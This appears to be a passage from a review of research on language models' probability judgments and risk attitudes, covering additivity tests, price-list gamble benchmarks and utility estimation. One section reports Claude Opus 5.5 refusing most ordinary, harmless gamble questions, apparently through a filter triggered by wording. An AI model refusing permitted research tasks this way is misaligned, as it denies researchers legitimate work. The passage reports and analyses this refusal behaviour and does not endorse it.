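*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which asked models about 14 moral dilemmas, takes account of this asymmetry. Anyone who agrees that a person should do something must reject the claim that the person should not do it. But someone can consistently reject both claims, for example when the action is optional. The reversed sign in the pilot therefore shows that models tended to give two high ratings for salience and two low ones for recommendations, not that they changed from optimism to pessimism.

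### Additivity in people and models

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so different descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) summarises the theory's main predictions. The probabilities people give to an event and its opposite should total about 100%, but when people separately judge three or more possibilities that cover every case, the total should exceed 100%. Listing the components of an event should also raise the probability people give it.

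According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Tversky and Koehler explained the excess by the attention that a detailed description draws to an event's components. An account that only ever raises probabilities can't explain why pairs add up to 100%, since that requires one answer to fall when the other rises. The rival explanation is random error. Suppose a person estimates probabilities by counting remembered cases and misreads each one with probability d. A true probability P then becomes, on average,

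(1 − 2d)P + d.

If d is 10%, a chance of 80% becomes 74% and a chance of 20% becomes 26%, so the pair still adds up to 100%. But three possibilities with a chance of one third each become 36.7% each, or 110% in total. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' repeated estimates varied most near the middle of the scale, which is a sign of similar noise. Such noise can't explain Skew, however, because it leaves the average sum of a pair at 100%.

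People's answers don't always add up to 100%, though support theory predicts that they will. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalysed Americans' pre-election estimates of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning particular states in 2020. The sum of the two estimates for a state differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points. When GPT-5 played the same participants, the average difference was less than 0.01 points.

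GPT-5's task was easier than the one in OptimismBench. GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and the survey began with the six questions about single states, so it could often subtract an earlier answer from 100. The questions also named a rival winner instead of using "not".

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, directly tested how putting related questions in one prompt affects consistency. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's return on a stock, divided into four ranges. Its answers were more consistent when one prompt asked about both an event and its opposite, and almost perfectly consistent when one prompt covered all 14 events that the ranges can form. Inconsistencies remained when every question came in a separate request. Randomness explains little of this inconsistency, because 95% of the answers were identical across five runs.

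### Sums that miss 100 without good or bad outcomes

If optimism caused positive Skew, the effect should disappear when neither outcome is desirable. Li and colleagues in effect tested this. They gave models 160 short texts with three possible labels each, such as "implies", "contradicts" or "neither" for the relation between two statements. For each label, they asked separately for the probability that it applied and the probability that it did not, which produced 480 pairs. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities, the pairs added up to 105.4% on average, equivalent to a Skew of +5.4. The commercial model Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, had the same average.

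A Skew of this size would count as optimism in OptimismBench, where Gemini 3 Flash scored +5.1. A positive score can therefore arise without any good news to be optimistic about. The larger scores may have a different cause, since Li and colleagues tested different models on a different task.

Exactly one of the three labels applied to each text, so Li and colleagues could also tell which answers were too high. The probabilities for the three labels should average 33.3%, and those for their opposites 66.7%. Jev gave the labels 38.0% on average and was nearly right about the opposites. Qwen was nearly right about the labels but gave their opposites 4.6 points too much. The two models therefore made different errors, even though their sums were the same. OptimismBench can't locate errors this way because its design doesn't determine the correct average probability of success.

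Sums can also fall below 100. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) measured what percentages words such as "likely" and "unlikely" express. For all four pairs of opposite words, the average percentages across 19 models added up to less than 100, and people showed the same tendency more strongly. The OptimismBench formula would count these results as pessimism, although they concern only the meanings of words.

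### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Cho and Koshiyama describe an earlier study of acquiescence as measuring a "yes-bias", but Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, actually reported a lean towards "no" in English. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts in several forms, including a choice between two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clause was valid. GPT-4o chose the second named option for 1,265 of the 3,394 English questions, but answered "no" to 2,145 of them in yes-or-no form.

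In English, all five models tended to reject the answer suggested in the question, whether that took a "no" or a "yes". When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" meant that the model accepted the clause. A consistent model would therefore have answered "no" as often as it chose the first option, such as "Valid", in the neutral form. All five models answered "no" less often than that. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times. Braun compared the "no" answers with choices of the second option instead, and concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, which the counts don't support. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

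The answer format may explain part of the conflict with OptimismBench. Li and colleagues also recorded Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" and "no" when it had to answer in one word. The probabilities of "yes" for a statement and its opposite added up to 73.6% on average, a Skew of −26.4, compared with +5.4 for the probabilities Qwen stated. In its one-word answers, Qwen favoured "no" for both a statement and its opposite in 196 of the 480 pairs, and "yes" for both in four. In its stated probabilities, it favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in ten. A model can therefore favour "no" for both a statement and its opposite in one-word answers and still state high probabilities for the outcomes it is asked about.

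Another possible cause of positive Skew is that models overlook the word "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on negated versions of questions they had answered correctly. The models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. In OptimismBench, a model that gave passing a 60% chance and overlooked "not" would also give not passing 60%, for a Skew of +20.

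Overlooked negations can't easily explain the averages, though. If GPT-5.4 had overlooked every "not", its failure estimate would have equalled its success estimate of 54.2%, and its Skew would have been +8.4, lower than the +9.7 in the pilot. Haiku's Skew would have been slightly negative. Overlooked negations could produce the observed scores only if they were concentrated in scenarios where success looked likely.

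### Designs that separate optimism from acquiescence

A better test would keep the event the same and change who benefits from it. Suppose a model is given a town's weather report and then told about either a farmer who needs rain tomorrow or a couple who have planned an outdoor wedding for that day. The table shows the answers of two imaginary forecasters who both believe the chance of rain is 50%. One adds five percentage points to good outcomes and takes five from bad ones, and the other adds five to whichever outcome the question names.

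| Question | Optimist | Yes-leaner |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer: will it rain? | 55% | 55% |
| Farmer: will it stay dry? | 45% | 55% |
| Couple: will it rain? | 45% | 55% |
| Couple: will it stay dry? | 55% | 55% |

The optimist's answers for each story add up to 100, so its Skew is zero, while the yes-leaner's is +10. The researcher can measure optimism as half the difference between the chance of rain in the farmer's story and in the couple's. This gives five points for the optimist and zero for the yes-leaner, whose bias is the same in both stories. The researcher doesn't need to know the outcomes, but the test assumes that the person in the story provides no information about the event. This is reasonable for rain, because wishes don't affect the weather, but a story about a business owner might reveal something about the business.

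OptimismBench used a similar design, changing the person in a scenario from a stranger to "you" or a close friend. But success was good for all of them, so changing the person never turned a good outcome into a bad one. Malberg and colleagues changed the subject from an unspecified person to the model itself, whose real chances may differ from that person's.

A researcher could also test neutral pairs, such as by asking for the chance that a committee will choose a blue logo and the chance that it will choose a green one, when neither choice is preferable. If a model's answers to such questions also add up to 110, desirability isn't needed to explain the excess.

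Separating the effect of desirability from that of negation requires four questions about each scenario: whether the shop will stay open, whether it will close, whether it will not stay open and whether it will not close. A question such as "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) includes questions that begin "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

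Someone who only needs a forecast can ask for both probabilities, then average the stated chance of success with 100% minus the stated chance of failure. If the answers are 60% for success and 55% for failure, the forecast is the average of 60% and 45%, or 52.5%. Averaging removes any bias that raises both answers equally, but it doesn't remove optimism.

### What coherence shows about accuracy

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys all the rules of probability, including additivity. Someone with incoherent probabilities may accept a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees a loss. For example, if they value a ticket that pays $100 on success at $60 and a ticket that pays $100 on failure at $55, they will pay $115 for the two and receive $100 whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of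 bets guarantees such a loss.

If the stated chances of success and failure add up to 110%, we know before the outcome that at least one of them must be off by five points or more. But answers can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster who always says 50% also passes the additivity test.

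A breach of additivity can have little effect on the Brier score. If a pair of probabilities adds up to 1 + s, subtracting s/2 from each makes them coherent and lowers the average Brier score of the two questions by (s/2)², whichever outcome occurs. Correcting a Skew of 10 points therefore improves the score by only 0.0025, whereas a coherent forecaster who says 80/20 when the true chance is 50% has an expected score 0.09 worse than an accurate one. The improvement is guaranteed only for the average of the two questions. For example, changing 60/55 to 52.5/47.5 makes the answer about success worse if success follows.

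Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherence could stand in for accuracy before outcomes are known. They used ten kinds of logical check, including additivity, and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee. For probabilities p and q of an event and its opposite, the violation is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

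This formula penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. On questions from prediction websites, forecasters with larger additivity violations tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.60. On questions based on news articles, the correlation was −0.36, so the less additive forecasters tended to be more accurate. Violations of a check on conditional probabilities were more strongly correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues note that some of the relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

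Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between coherence and accuracy among 15 newer models. Ranking the models by coherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit from betting against the models varied about a hundredfold, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Making a model much more coherent may therefore improve its accuracy only slightly.

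Better calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common methods of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged. Models can also obey one rule and break another. In OptimismBench's additional tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, but in 29% of comparisons its estimates moved the wrong way as the evidence grew stronger.

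Making forecasts coherent has had mixed effects on accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks involved but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several methods on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. For each of 1,587 questions, they generated related questions, such as ones about the opposite event and a set of alternatives, and collected the forecaster's probability and reasoning for each.

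Moving the probabilities to the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method was to train a small model to read all the forecasts in a group together with the reasoning behind them, which improved the score by 9.3% but left some contradictions in place. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence the forecaster had gathered for related questions, not from making the probabilities coherent.

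## Choosing between a sure amount and a gamble

Researchers can study how much risk a model accepts by telling it the odds of a gamble, so that its beliefs about the odds can't explain its choices. They offer the same gamble against a series of sure amounts, called a price list, and look for the amount at which the model stops gambling. Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities based their November 2026 benchmark on this method.

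### From choices to a certainty equivalent

In the basic prompt, the model chooses between a sure amount of 5 to 15 play-money tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The model faces each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times, making 550 choices in all. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model should gamble when the sure amount is below 10 and take the sure amount when it is above 10.

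For each sure amount x, the researchers record how often the model took it, and they fit an S-shaped curve to these shares:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))).

The curve crosses 50% at x = −a/b. This switching point is the model's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, as a share of the expected value. The table gives four imaginary models as examples, and its middle columns list the share of runs in which each model takes the sure amount.

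| Model | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, takes the sure amount at a tie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 9.5 | −5% |
| Neutral, gambles at a tie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.5 | +5% |
| Cautious, switches sharply | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.5 | −25% |
| Cautious, switches gradually | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% | 97% | 7.5 | −25% |

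The two cautious models have the same certainty equivalent, but when the sure amount is 8 tokens, only the choice of the one that switches sharply is predictable. People usually switch gradually between the gamble and the sure amount. Most of the frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested switched within a single step, though Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several tests.

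The first two rows show why a risk-neutral model rarely scores exactly 10. At a sure 10 tokens, the options have equal expected value, so the model has no reason to prefer either. If it takes the sure amount, it gambles at 9 but not at 10, and the curve crosses 50% at 9.5. How to treat a tie is a matter of convention. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which tests how well a risk-neutral rule predicts models' choices, counts every tie as a predicted gamble.

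A slightly cautious model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.2 would also score 9.5, because it would gamble when offered 9 and stop gambling at 10. Mikaelson and colleagues report a confidence interval of 9.02 to 9.98 for a score of 9.50, which covers almost the whole gap between the two offers. A score of 9.5 is therefore consistent with risk neutrality, but also with a premium of up to −10%.

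For a sense of scale, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) uses data from a 2003 experiment in Zurich, in which 179 people valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs. Their average certainty equivalent was 15.16 francs, compared with an expected value of 19 francs, a premium of −20%. Individual answers ranged from 1 franc to 20.

### Steadier answers, closer to neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues measured how much the certainty equivalent varies between runs of the same prompt (test-retest reliability) and how much it changes when the prompt is altered in ways that shouldn't matter. They wrote 37 versions with the same content but different wording, format or tone. Some used phrases such as "5 in 10 times", some used tables or computer code, and others sounded like a legal contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. About 30 other versions added a sentence, such as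 "My poker group will see your answer" or "It is a Tuesday". They also swapped the order of the options and showed the eleven offers either together or separately.

The results are spreads in tokens, so lower numbers mean steadier answers:

| Model | Repeated runs | Rewordings | Added sentences | Option order | Offers together or separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
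| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 is clearly the least steady of the four models in Mikaelson and colleagues' table, although they write at one point that it is substantially more stable than the others.

The zeros do not rule out every effect. The figures for rewordings and added sentences cover only the 80% of versions that varied least, so a few versions may have had an effect. The list also uses only whole numbers, so it can miss small changes. For example, a model's true certainty equivalent could fall from 9.9 to 9.1 without changing any of its choices.

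OpenAI's newer models were closer to risk-neutral. The full-size GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, averaged over several ways of asking, which is a premium of −24%. The average rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, close to the score of a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount at ties. Answers also became steadier over these generations, with a few exceptions.

The smaller OpenAI models moved toward neutrality less directly. The smallest version fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, and the middle one rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1. Mikaelson and colleagues call the 10.02 risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral model that chose at random when the two options had equal expected value would score about the same. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

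### Larger stakes

For the stakes experiment, the researchers switched to dollars and raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, so the $10 million version paid $5 million or $15 million. The 41 sure amounts were spaced only 2.5% of the expected value apart, which makes the tie problem negligible.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
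|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about −10% | about −24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about −5% | about −15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about −8% |

At the highest stake, Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

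Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the frontier models grow more cautious as the stakes rise. They suggest that the models may imitate human caution in the training data, or that post-training may make them more careful when more is at stake. Diminishing marginal utility of money would produce a similar pattern. Someone with savings of $100,000 and logarithmic utility would show almost no premium at $10, about −6% at $100,000 and −13% at $10 million. A model could reproduce this pattern by answering as a typical person would.

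The largest stakes effect came from a separate set of bare gambles with expected values of only $4 to $200. GLM-5.2 valued a 50% chance of $8 at about $2.75 and a 50% chance of $400 at about $65, so its premium went from −31% to −68%. GLM-5.2 had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 in the token game, so it would have appeared risk-neutral in an evaluation that used only tokens.

### Choosing for someone else

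The researchers then varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a person or another AI system. For the last two, the prompt asked the model to estimate what the recipient would prefer. In some versions, a person's tokens converted to $10 each, and an AI system's tokens determined either how many extra GPU cores (processors for running AI) it would get or how strongly developers would steer its future answers towards helpfulness.

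| Model | Its own tokens | A person's tokens | Another AI's tokens | Change from its own tokens to a person's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | −1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | −1.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | −1.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | −1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0 |

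All the models that distinguished between recipients were most cautious when choosing for a person. This may not reflect their own attitude to risk. Most people are risk-averse, so a model that tries to choose as a person would has good reason to switch to the sure amount earlier. Its choices then depend on its beliefs about someone else's preferences. If models are meant to choose as the recipient would, GPT-5.6 Sol's identical answers for every recipient look like a failure to represent the person.

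The whole-number list also limits what can be concluded from Llama's scores. The change from 10.44 when choosing for itself to 9.58 when choosing for a person is statistically reliable, but a risk-neutral model could produce both scores by breaking ties differently, taking the gamble for itself and the sure 10 tokens for a person. Kimi's change is more informative because, when choosing for a person, it took sure amounts of 8 and 9 tokens over a gamble with an expected value of 10.

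Adding a consequence usually made models more cautious. Of the 20 shifts that passed the study's significance test, 18 were towards the sure amount. When Opus 5 chose for itself, GPU cores lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.51 tokens and steering lowered it by 1.06. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any consequence. The steering result is hard to interpret, because ever stronger steering may bring a model little extra benefit. That would lower its certainty equivalent even without any aversion to risk.

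### Realistic decisions

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 scenarios in which the model makes a practical decision. Six concern human affairs, such as choosing a crop during a drought or a treatment for a fatal disease, and seven concern AI systems, such as choosing how much computing power to risk on an upgrade. In each scenario, the model still chooses between a sure result and a gamble with even odds.

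Percentage premiums can mislead because the scenarios differ in spread. No sensible agent accepts less than a gamble's worst outcome, so the premium can't fall below −15% for a gamble that pays 8.5 or 11.5, but it can reach −100% for one that pays 0 or 20. The researchers therefore also report where the certainty equivalent lies on a scale from the worst outcome (0) to the best (1). On this scale, neutrality is 0.5 for every gamble with even odds, and GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens becomes 0.38. They preferred this to fitting a utility function because they read earlier work, such as *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), as not supporting a single stable utility function for language models.

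They next compared each answer with the same model's choice in a bare gamble of similar size and spread. Sonnet 5's answers did not clearly differ from this baseline in any scenario. Those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly differed only in a decision about a pension fund. Opus 5's answers clearly differed in nine of the 13 scenarios and were more cautious each time.

In the pension scenario, a fund manager chooses between a fixed annual return and a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini all sometimes chose a fixed return of 5.5% or 6% over the gamble, which averages 7%. In its explanations, Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had the higher expected return, but gave three reasons for choosing the fixed return: pensions are fixed promises, a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them, and luck can't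 even out over a single bet.

Opus 5's choices shifted most in a scenario about autonomy. One set of rules lets an AI system make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. The other gives it an even chance of making 80 or, after errors and a safety review, only 10. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and its switching point was near the gamble's worst outcome. When offered a fixed 34, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average of 45 and gambled.

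Opus 5 may prefer to make fewer unreviewed decisions, so this should not be called extreme risk aversion. It wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." If a model would choose 14 unreviewed decisions over 45 even when both are certain, its refusal of the gamble is not evidence about its attitude to risk. A researcher could check by offering a choice between a certain 14 and a certain 45. The same check would test the neutral models, whose answers treat each extra unreviewed decision as equally valuable.

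### Refusals by Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every request to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no consequence, and 69% of requests to choose tokens for a person. In the scenarios, it refused 70% of requests about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had each refused none of roughly 18,000 requests.

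Mikaelson and colleagues describe this as more extreme risk aversion, but their data suggest a reaction to wording. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused up to a third of requests for some gambles presented without a story. The safety filter returned no reasons for these refusals. A refusal has no switching point, so counting it as a choice of the sure amount would record the filter's sensitivity to wording as a risk premium.

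### The expected-value explanation

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that the newer models became steadier and more neutral together because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. This calculation gives the same result whatever the tone of the prompt.

Early OpenAI models behaved as this explanation predicts. They were closer to risk-neutral when the calculation was easier, either because they were shown all the offers together rather than separately or because they wrote out their reasoning rather than giving only an answer. The effect of written reasoning is good evidence for the hypothesis, but the effect of showing the offers together has another possible cause. The offers ran from 5 to 15, so the middle of the list was 10, the same as the gamble's expected value, and a model that simply switched its choice there would also look risk-neutral.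 A list from 2 to 12 would help distinguish the two causes, because its middle is 7 while the expected value is still 10.

The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In six, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often. They also used two other language models to classify the models' written explanations. Among explanations for choices that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

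However, most of the older models could already do the arithmetic. Most models, old or new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the cases where they chose against it, and outside the GLM family, calculation errors explained at most 5% of these cases. In four of the families, the older model followed the story rather than the numbers more often than its successor did. The change therefore seems to be in how much weight models give to the expected value they calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that written explanations may not reveal what caused a choice.

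*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides independent support. The study gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff. The choices of leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had a correlation below 0.5 and depended much more on the order of the options and the wording of gains and losses. Among the open models, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B belonged to the conversational group and its mathematical version to the reasoning group, so training in mathematical reasoning appears to be the main factor separating the groups.

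Two findings don't fit a simple version of the explanation. In the stakes experiment, the prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so no model had to calculate it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still turned down gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount when millions of dollars were at stake. Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models often moved further from expected value when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence.

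Models can also give stable answers when they aren't maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a low result triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were risk-averse in these scenarios, and rewording moved their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In other risk-averse scenarios, where a low result just meant less revenue or fewer trips, the same rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively conclude that answers are stable when only one rule makes sense in a scenario, whether that rule is to maximise the average result or never to risk the disaster.

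Models also have not always become more neutral as they improved. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on six classic questions about preferences, several of them about risk. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and the newer and larger Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

Post-training can also make models more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models with five tasks. In one, the model chose among six options, ranging from a sure 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. Training some models further to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, even when prompted to take risks. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Developers' choices in post-training could therefore explain why Opus 5 is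 more cautious than its rivals, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Whether arithmetic is a risk attitude

Economists often define risk attitude by choices alone. By that definition, a model that always picks the option with the higher expected value is risk-neutral, even if it only compares two numbers, such as 10 and 9. But people who ask about a model's risk attitude usually want to predict its choices in other situations, including ones where nobody supplies the probabilities and amounts. If the model follows this rule only when a prompt looks like a textbook exercise, the rule would be a poor guide to those choices.

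The evidence on how far the rule extends is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini applied it to processor speed, grain harvests and their own autonomy, so it isn't limited to play money. But all of these prompts included the odds and outcomes. Ge and colleagues also presented gambles as lists of past results, from which the models had to judge the odds. With these lists, the leading reasoning models stayed fairly close to expected value, but conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved sharply away from it.

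Arithmetic alone also doesn't determine which quantity an agent should average. In the pension scenario, the gamble's average annual return is 7%. But returns compound, so after ten years the fund will have grown to either 3.11 or 1.22 times its original size, an average of 2.16. A fixed return would have to be 8.0% a year to match that. An agent that is neutral about the annual rate therefore switches to the fixed return at 7%, and one that is neutral about final wealth switches at 8%. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 replies that calculated compounded wealth or a similar quantity, most of them from newer models.

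Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for certain, or $2.50. People made similar errors on both, which suggests that some apparent risk attitudes are difficulties with calculation. *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* disputes this because the similarity came from the 75% of subjects who had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the task.

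Mirrors, which pay a gamble's expected value for certain, would be a useful test for language models. A model could be offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens and, as the mirror, "50% of 20 tokens, for certain". If it values the mirror at 10 tokens and the gamble at 8, it is risk-averse. If it values both at 8, it has misjudged the amount. If it values both at 10, it may just be calculating the expected value.

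A model can also give a cautious answer without anything like human caution behind it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, make this point with the St. Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite although people will pay only a small amount to play. They tested 28 models on the original game and on versions that changed features such as the number of rounds or the player's wealth. These variations can show whether a model's modest bid depends on the factors that make people cautious or only resembles a human answer.

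### What the gambles leave out

Every gamble in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark has even odds. People often give too much weight to small probabilities and to certainty, and a test at 50% would miss most of this. The Zurich subjects gave up a fifth of the expected value to avoid a 5% chance of getting nothing. A model could be risk-neutral at even odds but behave differently when there is a 1% chance of disaster, and its behavior in that second case matters more for safety.

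The payoffs are also hypothetical. The prompts mention GPU cores and money, but Mikaelson and colleagues don't claim that the models expect to receive them. Real stakes might change the choices, as real cash did for Holt and Laury's subjects.

The benchmark doesn't distinguish dislike of risk from diminishing utility. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that this matters less when a model maximises the number of tokens, since there is little reason to think tokens become more valuable as they accumulate. Their argument makes the neutral results easier to interpret than the cautious ones, which could still come from either one.

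It is also unknown whether these choices predict how a model acts when it carries out tasks as an agent instead of answering questions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier paper by Clatterbuck and Castro, reviewed research on people and concluded that actual behaviour is a more valid guide to risk attitudes than hypothetical choices. It also rated people's track records and general descriptions of themselves as more reliable than their choices among lotteries.

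An experiment with models trained to be cautious shows how much the format can matter. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained open models to value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, a premium of −24%. Some models learned from worked answers to gambles, and others from a written description of a risk-averse character. The researchers then changed the format, for example by having the model act through a software tool or divide a budget freely.

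Across four altered formats, Qwen models trained on worked answers made the intended choice only 46% to 57% of the time on average, while the best Qwen models trained on a character description did so 90% and 95% of the time. For Gemma models, training on worked answers was as good as training on a character description, or better. Without a fixed menu of options, models trained on worked answers often put the whole budget into the gamble, even though they had learned to be cautious. These tests still describe the gamble in the prompt, and Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future research whether their profiles predict risky conduct such as violating safety rules or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

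## Estimating and changing a risk-aversion parameter

A certainty equivalent describes a model's response to one gamble. To predict the model's choices among gambles it hasn't seen, researchers fit a utility function to many of its choices and summarise its risk attitude in one parameter. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster estimate this parameter from the scores a model gives to its possible answers.

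### Token scores as utilities

Their prompt describes two investment portfolios and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be "A" or "B". Under the softmax rule, the odds between the two answers depend only on the gap between their raw scores, u(A) and u(B), and on the temperature τ:

P(A)/P(B) = exp[(u(A) − u(B))/τ].

At a temperature of 1, a gap of one unit gives "A" a 73% share of the two answers' combined probability.

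In economics, the logit model assumes that a person adds a random shock to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total, u(i) + τε(i). If the shocks ε are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly lopsided bell shape, the softmax rule gives the exact choice probabilities. Economists can read an open model's scores directly, whereas they have to infer people's utilities from the choices people make.

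This equivalence holds for any set of scores, however erratic, so it doesn't show that a model has preferences. Whether one utility function explains the score gaps across many different menus is an empirical question. Buchanan and Foster use the function

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ is its standard deviation, both in percent. R is the average squared return. A positive β means risk aversion, and an agent with a β of zero looks only at expected return. Another number, κ, measures how strongly differences in utility affect the scores. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the odds of A over B is then

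κ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) − β(R(A) − R(B))].

Regressing the score gaps on the differences in μ and R gives the slopes κ and −κβ. Dividing the second slope by the first and reversing the sign gives β.

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while B has 12% and 20%. R is 100 + 25 = 125 for A and 400 + 144 = 544 for B. B's expected return is 7 points higher and its R is 419 higher, so an agent prefers B if β is below 7/419, or about 0.0167. If the expected returns are closer, say 10% with a standard deviation of 20% against 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, the threshold is 2/544, or about 0.0037.

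### Estimates for twelve models

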